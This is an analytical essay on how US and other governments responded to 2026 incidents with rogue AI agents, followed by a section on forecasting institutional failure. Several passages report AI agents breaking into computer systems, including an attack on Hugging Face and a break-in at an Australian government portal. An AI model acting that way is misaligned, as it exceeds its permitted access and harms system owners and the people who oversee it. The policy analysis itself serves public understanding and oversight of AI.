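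These state laws mainly require disclosure and audits. A company can comply with California's law by publishing a weak safety plan and following it, and still build a dangerous model. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in in less than half an hour. The European maximum for the same company would be $600 million.

Legislators in California and New York had tried to go further. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have barred companies from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing a disaster such as mass casualties, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025 as part of the RAISE Act, but the ban was dropped from the final version after the bill reached the governor.

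### Washington before the incidents

The United States has no federal law like these, and the Trump administration has tried to weaken the state ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the department then joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

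Trump changed course slightly in 2026, after new models raised fears about cyberattacks. On 2 June he signed an order that asks developers to submit certain models for voluntary government review 30 days before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Mondaq calls this "a notable departure" for an administration that had resisted measures that might slow AI.

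The executive order was a small departure from earlier policy. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, describes how Trump refused to sign an earlier draft in May, hours before the planned ceremony, reportedly after his former adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The final order disclaims any power to license models or require approval before release, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. In August, officials met the leading companies to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI companies were unhappy with the secrecy.

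### The reaction to the rogue agents

The attack on Hugging Face and the other incidents of summer 2026 led to a burst of activity in Washington. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI. They agreed to four kinds of control:

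- Monitoring of models during training and use, to stop them from hacking or helping anyone make weapons.
- An internal team to check that the monitoring works.
- An outside auditor.
- An independent committee of the board to review what the team and the auditor find.

The accord is one page long and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". According to Crowell & Moring, it suggests that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The 2023 promises were voluntary too and already included outside testing, so the main additions are the auditor and the board committee.

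The accord now has deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They agreed only to "aim" to have the board committees meet by that date. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but it will be harder for them to find out whether the auditor can see anything important.

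The accord could also conflict with competition law. The signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A company that wants to slow down only if its rivals do may therefore need the government's permission to coordinate with them.

The day after the signing, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that Altman declined to appear. Marius Hobbhahn, whose earlier scenario had the public forgetting an AI disaster as quickly as it forgets an oil spill, told the senators, "These are our warning shots." Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman, wanted AI developers to pay for the damage their products cause, as other manufacturers do. The law professor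 Paul Ohm supported strict liability for the worst harms, because criminal law usually requires proof of intent, and it's unclear whose intent counts when an AI agent breaks into a system.

The senators disagreed about China. Joni Ernst, a Republican, argued that China wouldn't pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that a government that censors the internet so heavily would let rogue agents operate unchecked. The hearing ended without agreement on next steps, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). That is weak evidence of failure, since hearings are meant to gather information and few end with a plan. It matters more that Congress still hadn't passed a law on these incidents by early December.

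The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, has gone further than Congress. Its investigation of AI companies became public on the day of the hearing (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Two weeks later, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands of more than 50 pages each, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC also plans to question senior executives under oath. Unlike the accord, these demands are mandatory. But the FTC's job here is to punish unfair or deceptive conduct, so it can more easily act against a company that misled people about its safeguards than against one that openly builds something dangerous.

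The courts may impose a narrower limit. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology has asked a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. Such an order would make another break-in far more expensive for the company, but it wouldn't stop it from training models.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

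On 25 September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They couldn't agree on a name for the dialogue, which the American statement calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese one an "AI Dialogue", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both governments planned another exchange in or by November.

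The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit there that the United States opposed any global regulation that might restrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). According to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*, Trump said the next day that he and Xi had agreed to create some common safety mechanisms, but he didn't name them.

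The clearest agreement between the US and China is that a human should be involved in any major military operation, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes beyond the agreement that Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent added that it wouldn't affect the competition for AI supremacy. The agreement does little about the danger that worries Yudkowsky, because companies can keep building more capable models even if their country's army keeps a human in charge of its missiles.

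Thorbecke doubts that the incident channel will help much. Chinese officials declined the Pentagon's call on a crisis line during the 2023 spy balloon affair. A hotline also does nothing until something has gone wrong. She sees more promise in direct exchanges between companies and researchers.

Xi has said that AI must stay under human control, and in September China published a safety framework warning that AI may be speeding up its own progress. But Beijing has also dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering", and suspects that calls to slow down are meant to hold China back. In the earlier example of two countries deciding whether to build, a ban without punishments failed if even one government thought the danger was mild. Neither the American nor the Chinese government acts as if it believes the higher estimates of the danger.

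### What the new Congress could pass

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will have at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so a united Democratic party would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so the party would need 11 Republican senators and roughly 30 Republican representatives. An AI law that Trump opposes is therefore much harder to pass than the majorities suggest.

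Members have proposed plenty of them. The table draws on Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

| Proposal | What it would do | Would it limit dangerous development? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Require audits, safety assessments and incident reports | Yes, in an emergency |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bar the release of superintelligence, and pause advanced AI until a safety agency exists | Yes |
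| AI Kill Switch Act | Require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and let the government order it | Only after certain catastrophic incidents |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Let victims of hacking by AI agents sue | Indirectly, by making accidents expensive |

The FRONTIER Act has the best claim to bipartisan support, since Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it together in July. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would be stronger than any in the state laws. But the Secretary serves the president, so the power could go unused under a president who thinks the danger is exaggerated.

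The bill may lose its bipartisan support. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an earlier draft would have overridden some state laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about advanced AI. In November, Trahan outlined a new version that would let stricter state laws stand. Obernolte hasn't endorsed the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

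Congress also has to decide who will write the law. House Democrats have considered a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it because it would take over part of their work. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas should go into a final bill.

More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate AI failures soon after they happen and advise Congress on a response. This is a small change, but it resembles the preparation that Yudkowsky and Soares ask for. If another incident follows, at least some legislators will have already thought about what to do.

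### Reasons to oppose new rules

Many opponents of these laws think the danger is small, or that the rules would cost more than they are worth. If the danger is small, doing little is an adequate response.

In Shenzhen, Trump called AI the greatest technological change since the Industrial Revolution, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. He said it was almost entirely good, with a few bad parts that need careful handling. On that view, a pause would do far more harm than good.

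FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has a different objection. He warns that big companies may use safety fears to lobby for rules that work as a "moat" against smaller competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). He prefers strict enforcement of existing law, and has suggested that developers should be liable for any harm when their cybersecurity tests lead to real hacks. His agency is investigating the companies, so his position can't be dismissed as indifference.

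Businesses also complain about having to follow many different state laws. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gives the example of laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do so. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Schruers wants one national standard. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that three years would be too long to block state laws because "Three years is a lifetime in AI".

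CCIA's chief economist estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so nearly all of the estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow businesses down. This argument for overriding state laws is also weaker for frontier laws than for rules on hiring or websites, because only a few very large companies train the models that frontier laws cover, and they can afford to write a safety plan for each state.

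The size of the risk matters more for some proposals than for others. Even a small chance of catastrophe could justify a duty to report incidents, because the burden is small. A permanent ban on superintelligence would also prevent any benefits the technology might bring, so supporters of a ban have to show that the danger is large or that nobody will learn to control the technology.

### Why most of the response is voluntary

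Public inattention no longer explains much about how governments have responded to AI danger. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults in spring 2025, 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of US adults said AI was developing "too fast". Eight in ten also said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure AI stays under human control, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

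These answers don't show that voters care most about catastrophe. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice of candidates, but the question combined the two, and many people dislike data centres because of electricity bills and water use. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres. In March 2026, the Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults in Britain read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. Extinction came last, with a score of 14 out of 100, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. A month earlier, the campaign group PauseAI had held its biggest protest yet, with about 300 people.

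Congress has responded to the problems that voters feel most directly. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would protect households from the energy costs of data centres and change the rules for federal permits. No AI safety bill has come close to that much support. This fits Healy and Malhotra's research on disaster relief, since voters notice higher electricity prices but not a catastrophe that was prevented.

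Money gives politicians another reason to hold back from regulating AI. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. Meta also spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. In December a new group called Irreplaceable began campaigning to halt frontier AI, with a budget of at least $1 million.

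These sums show which side can pay for more advertising, but not how many votes the advertising changed. Leading the Future supports candidates from both parties, so we can't tell from the Democrats' victory whether its money was wasted. The industry can also lose badly when both parties oppose what it wants, as it did in the 99 to 1 vote in 2025.

Rivalry with China explains some of the inaction, but less than politicians claim. It gives the United States a reason not to pause, but no obvious reason to reject mandatory incident reports, which would barely slow anyone down and would help the government protect American networks. A government worried mainly about China should also have been strict about chips. Instead, the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and by May it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and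 AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. In November, after a spying scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, the Commerce Department began to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips abroad.

Real disagreement about the risk explains the refusal to slow down AI better than rivalry does. Trump says that AI is almost entirely good, and his administration became more cautious when the danger was cyberattacks, a threat it already believed in. Bernie Sanders, who believes that AI could escape human control, proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence. Each is doing roughly what his stated beliefs would justify. Politicians who believe the warnings but propose nothing would be better evidence that incentives explain the refusal.

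Disagreement about extinction doesn't explain the lack of more modest measures, because people who disagree about it can still agree that a company should report a break-in by its own agents. Hawley and his Democratic colleagues already agree on this, and the FRONTIER Act would require such reports. If Congress can't pass even that requirement in 2027, company lobbying, quarrels over committee powers and the dispute about state laws are likelier causes than disagreement about extinction. If Congress passes it and Trump vetoes it, the obstacle will have been one president, whose term ends in January 2029.

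## How well anyone has forecast institutional failure

To show that institutional failure is predictable in the strictest sense, someone has to name a failure before it happens. Investigators can usually find a memo warning of a disaster after it has happened, but the memo is weak evidence that the failure was predictable unless we also know how many similar warnings were not followed by a disaster.

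### Surprises that leaders should have seen coming

In 2004 Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins, two experts on negotiation, published the book *Predictable Surprises*. By their definition, a predictable surprise catches an organisation off guard even though its leaders had all the information they needed to foresee it. According to American City & County's *EXTRA, EXTRA/Predicting the predictable surprise*, they use the September 11 attacks and the collapse of Enron as examples, and blame such failures on cognitive, organisational and political biases. They look for six features:

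- Leaders know about the problem and know that it won't solve itself.
- People in the organisation can see it getting worse.
- A solution costs money now and pays off later.
- The cost is certain, but the benefit is only the avoidance of a loss that might never come.
- People prefer to leave things as they are.
- A small, vocal group gains from inaction.

This is a good description of problems that leaders are tempted to neglect, but it doesn't distinguish the ones they neglect from the ones they solve. Ozone depletion had most of these features in the early 1980s, including chemical companies that gained from delay, and governments dealt with it. People have mostly applied the label after the fact. Wikipedia's *Predictable surprise* lists the Iraq War, the subprime mortgage crisis and the government's response to Hurricane Katrina as examples. Global warming is an exception, because Bazerman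 called it a predictable surprise in 2006, before most of the expected damage had happened.

Labels applied afterwards are suspect because of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more foreseeable than it was. The classic evidence is a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, which a medical journal reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). Students read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas that began in 1814. The possible endings were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Fischhoff told one group nothing about the ending and gave each of four other groups a different ending as the true one. Everyone then estimated from the account how likely each ending had been.

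In an experiment by Fischhoff, students gave a higher probability to whichever ending they believed had happened, even when that ending was false. MediaCat's *I knew it all along* puts the average difference at about 11%. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they didn't know the ending, and they still overestimated what they would have known.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* records three attempts to repeat the work, with mixed results. Chen and colleagues reproduced the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people, but the other two failed, including one in 2025. A bias of this size could make a fairly vague warning look clear, but it can't explain away a detailed one. The best protection is to use only what people wrote beforehand.

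### What three exercises found

Emergency planners sometimes rehearse a disaster and write down what went wrong. Their reports are among the best evidence that people can predict institutional failures, because they describe specific faults to the officials responsible for fixing them.

| Exercise | Imagined disaster | What planners warned about | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Pam, July 2004 | A slow hurricane floods New Orleans | Many residents would have no way to leave, and rescuers would need far more boats and shelters | Katrina stranded tens of thousands of people in August 2005 |
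| Cygnus, October 2016 | A severe flu pandemic in Britain | Hospitals and social care couldn't cope with the extra patients | In spring 2020 hospitals discharged about 25,000 patients to care homes, many without a COVID-19 test |
| Crimson Contagion, January to August 2019 | Flu from China kills 586,000 Americans | Too few masks and ventilators, confusion over which agency was in charge, and different rules on closing schools | All of these problems appeared in spring 2020 |

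The exercises also missed a lot. Pam's planners expected more than 60,000 deaths, while Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people, largely because many more residents evacuated than the planners had assumed. They expected water to pour over the levees but didn't foresee that floodwalls would collapse. Cygnus started with a flu pandemic that was already widespread, so it didn't test whether Britain could trace contacts or carry out a lockdown. Britain's official COVID-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Crimson Contagion's main findings didn't include the risk of faulty tests, which delayed the American response by weeks in February 2020.

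Officials' responses to the warnings are evidence about Yudkowsky's law of continued failure, although a bad rehearsal is a much smaller shock than a disaster. Cygnus is the strongest evidence for the law. By June 2020, more than three years after the exercise, the British government had fully carried out only 8 of its 22 recommendations, partly because it had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. Crimson Contagion is much weaker evidence because its main session ended only five months before the first American case of COVID-19, too little time for even a very good health department to rebuild the country's mask industry.

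An exercise produces a conditional forecast that a certain fault will appear if nobody fixes it, so fixing the fault doesn't make the forecast wrong. But planners hold exercises to find faults, so nearly every exercise finds some. People also remember mainly the exercises that were followed by a similar disaster. In June 2001, American officials rehearsed a smallpox attack in an exercise called Dark Winter. No such attack has happened, so nobody can check most of its warnings. To score exercises fairly, researchers would need to take every fault that planners reported in, say, fifty exercises and count how many appeared in a later emergency.

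### The index that ranked the United States first

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index. It gave 195 countries scores out of 100 for their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. The average was about 40.

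The Global Health Security Index's ranking soon looked badly wrong. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) compared 36 rich countries in May 2020 by their cases, deaths, tests and recoveries, and placed the United States 32nd and Britain 35th. But the comparison was crude, because countries scored worse if they found more cases. Iceland came first for testing and second to last for cases. The paper also gave Britain a recovery rate of 0.45%, evidently because Britain wasn't counting recoveries, and New Zealand an impossible 124%.

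Later studies of the index used better measures of deaths. A country that tests few people and registers few deaths will report a low toll, and such countries usually score badly on preparedness. Researchers can partly correct for this by using excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number for the period. Age is another problem, because COVID-19 mostly killed old people, and countries with high scores tend to have older populations.

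Suppose two countries each have a million people, and the disease would normally kill 1% of those over 65 and 0.05% of everyone else.

| | Older, well-prepared country | Younger, badly prepared country |
|---|---|---|
| People over 65 | 200,000 | 30,000 |
| Reported deaths | 1,800 | 157 |
| Excess deaths | 1,800 | 1,570 |
| Deaths expected from its age structure | 2,400 | 785 |
| Excess deaths ÷ expected deaths | 0.75 | 2 |

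The well-prepared country did more than eleven times worse on reported deaths. Counting unreported deaths almost closes the gap, and also adjusting for age reverses it. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* makes the same corrections to real data from each country's first 300 days. A 10% higher index score was associated with a 3% higher reported death rate, but with a 7% lower rate after correction for missing data and a 10% lower rate after correction for age as well. Only the last result was statistically significant, and only barely.

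Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) made both corrections for 183 countries in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*. They divided each country's excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 by the number it would have had if each age group had died at the American rate. Before the age correction, countries with higher scores had slightly more deaths (a correlation of 0.11, weak enough to be chance). After it, they had fewer (−0.39). The main analysis used the 2021 edition of the index, which couldn't have been a forecast, but the 2019 edition gave nearly identical results.

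That is only modest support for the index, because a correlation of −0.39 means the scores account for about 15% of the variation between countries. The link also disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues used excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. For countries that scored below 40, the estimates Ledesma and colleagues preferred were generally two to three times the World Health Organization's. All these estimates rely on statistical models where governments don't record most deaths, so whether the index worked depends largely on guesses about poor countries. Several of the researchers also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index.

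No correction justifies the index's most famous result, its ranking of the United States. By the same age-adjusted measure, 40 of the 57 high-income countries did better. In the index's defence, Ledesma and colleagues say it was an inventory of resources and plans, not a prediction of how governments would behave. Such an inventory can help a government decide what to buy, but the American case shows that it may be a poor guide to whether the government will use what it has.

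### Trust and effective government

One part of the index, a rating of general government effectiveness, had a correlation of −0.60 with age-adjusted deaths. It accounts for about 36% of the differences in deaths between countries, more than twice as much as the full index. The rating belongs to a broader category covering political and social conditions, which was the only category that still predicted deaths with all three sets of estimates.

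Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, studied 177 countries up to September 2021. After adjusting for age and other factors, they found that preparedness scores didn't predict infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. If trust was the cause, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country might have prevented 13% of the world's infections. Doing the same for trust between people might have prevented 40% (plausible range 24% to 51%).

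The likely reason is that governments depended on people to stay at home, wear masks and get vaccinated. *A practical agenda for incorporating trust into pandemic preparedness and response* links trust to all three. But trust may partly be a proxy for something else, such as low inequality or a trustworthy government. Ledesma and colleagues found that public confidence in government predicted fewer deaths, but that trust in official health advice did not after they adjusted for income.

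Before the COVID-19 pandemic, forecasters could have used data on social trust to predict which places would do badly. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* drew on surveys from 2002 to 2018 and found fewer deaths where Americans had trusted each other more. But researchers picked trust from dozens of possible factors after they knew which countries had done badly. Trust is therefore a promising way to forecast how places will do in the next pandemic, but its link to deaths in this one doesn't count as a successful forecast.

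### Grading the forecasts about AI

Forecasts about the response to AI have the advantage of predating the events of 2026. Most of the numbers come from quick comments under So8res's October 2022 post on warning shots and from small prediction markets, where people bet on an outcome and the price serves as a probability.

| Forecast | Probability | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas Larsen, 2022: an AI warning shot occurs | Under 10% | Probably happened |
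| Eli Lifland, 2022: at least one warning shot occurs | 75% | Probably happened |
| A commenter called NickGabs, 2022: some government acts to reduce existential risk from AI | About 20% | Probably happened |
| A market, 2022: a prominent event makes mainstream researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028 | 7% | Probably happened |
| A market, April 2025: one event makes several AI organisations turn sharply to alignment by 20 October 2026 | 16% | Open to argument |
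| A market, November 2025: people seem to handle existential risk from AI seriously by the end of 2026 | 23% | Probably won't happen |
| Matthew Barnett, 2023: the United States adopts sensible rules on detecting deception by AI before 2035 | 60–90% | Open |

The attack on Hugging Face is the obvious candidate for a warning shot, and in the Senate Marius Hobbhahn called that summer's incidents warning shots. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists others, including a break-in by OpenAI's agents at a non-public Australian government portal. OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some of their work. The market's 7% probability therefore looks too low, although its wording also requires the event to have changed researchers' minds. Many who signed the July letter were mainly worried about AI research becoming automated, which isn't a single event.

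NickGabs's 20% forecast also looks too low. Biden's executive order followed a year later, and Europe and California now require developers to manage catastrophic risks. But NickGabs put the chance of government action that meaningfully reduces the risk at 5–10%, and nobody can yet tell whether any of these measures has done that.

These results favour Schubert and Barnett's view that people would react once the danger was visible. But three of the four depend on the same few months of 2026, so they aren't independent evidence. A single surprise also doesn't show that a forecaster has bad judgement, since events with a 7% chance should happen about one time in fourteen. To tell bad luck from bad judgement, we would need many forecasts from the same people on unrelated questions.

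The longer chains of probabilities are harder to grade. With the chance of a warning shot included, Larsen's estimates multiply to less than 5.6%, and Lifland's (75%, 50%, 35% and 5%) to 0.66%. The first step, a warning shot, is now fairly easy to check. Larsen's second step, a serious response, has partly happened, although OpenAI hasn't moved most of its resources to alignment.

Nobody can check Lifland's last step, the 5% chance that a good plan would be enough, because even if humanity survives, we can't observe what would have happened without the warning shots. The total also depends heavily on such guesses. If each of his last three figures were 1.5 times as large, the total would rise from 0.66% to 2.2%. Lifland described his numbers as very rough.

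Betting could make people more careful, but it works badly for the largest risks. When Habryka offered to bet against Larsen, he noted that nobody can collect on a bet that everyone will die.

### How wording protects a forecast

Barnett's forecast can't fail before 2035, and even then people may disagree about the result. He gave examples of what would count, such as testing a model in a simulation or checking its answers with a separate lie detector. But he also required the rules to be "sensible", and didn't say in his post whether a state law would be enough. If he is wrong, his range makes it hard to say by how much. A common score squares the gap between the forecast and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the rules never come, a forecast of 60% scores 0.36 and one of 90% scores 0.81.

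Detailed conditions can fail too. *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?*, a market on the prediction site Manifold, requires at least two organisations from a list to change direction in one part of its conditions and "more than 2" in another. The list leaves out Anthropic, which made some of the clearest changes in 2026. It also counts Google and its subsidiary DeepMind separately, so a change at one company might count twice. The market's creator promised to settle any ambiguity by his own judgement.

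The market *Will AI xrisk seem to be handled seriously by the end of 2026?* requires the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of the risk, either to change his mind or to lose his influence at Facebook. LeCun left Facebook's parent company, Meta, around the end of 2025 to found his own company. His departure apparently met the condition without anyone becoming more worried about AI. The market's author had warned that the question was "very subjective".

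Verbal forecasts are even harder to prove wrong. Soares wrote that warning shots "probably wouldn't change the picture much", but he gave no date and didn't say how much change would prove him wrong. He could accept every pause and new law of 2026 and still say that the picture is much the same. Barnett's claim that society would give AI nearly the attention it deserves is just as hard to prove wrong, because people disagree about how much attention AI deserves.

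A more useful forecast would be that by the end of 2027 Congress will pass a law requiring AI companies to tell the government within 30 days if their agents break into someone else's computers. Suppose one person gives this a 70% chance and another gives it 10%. If the law passes, the result favours the first person's view by 7 to 1, and if it doesn't, it favours the second's by 3 to 1.
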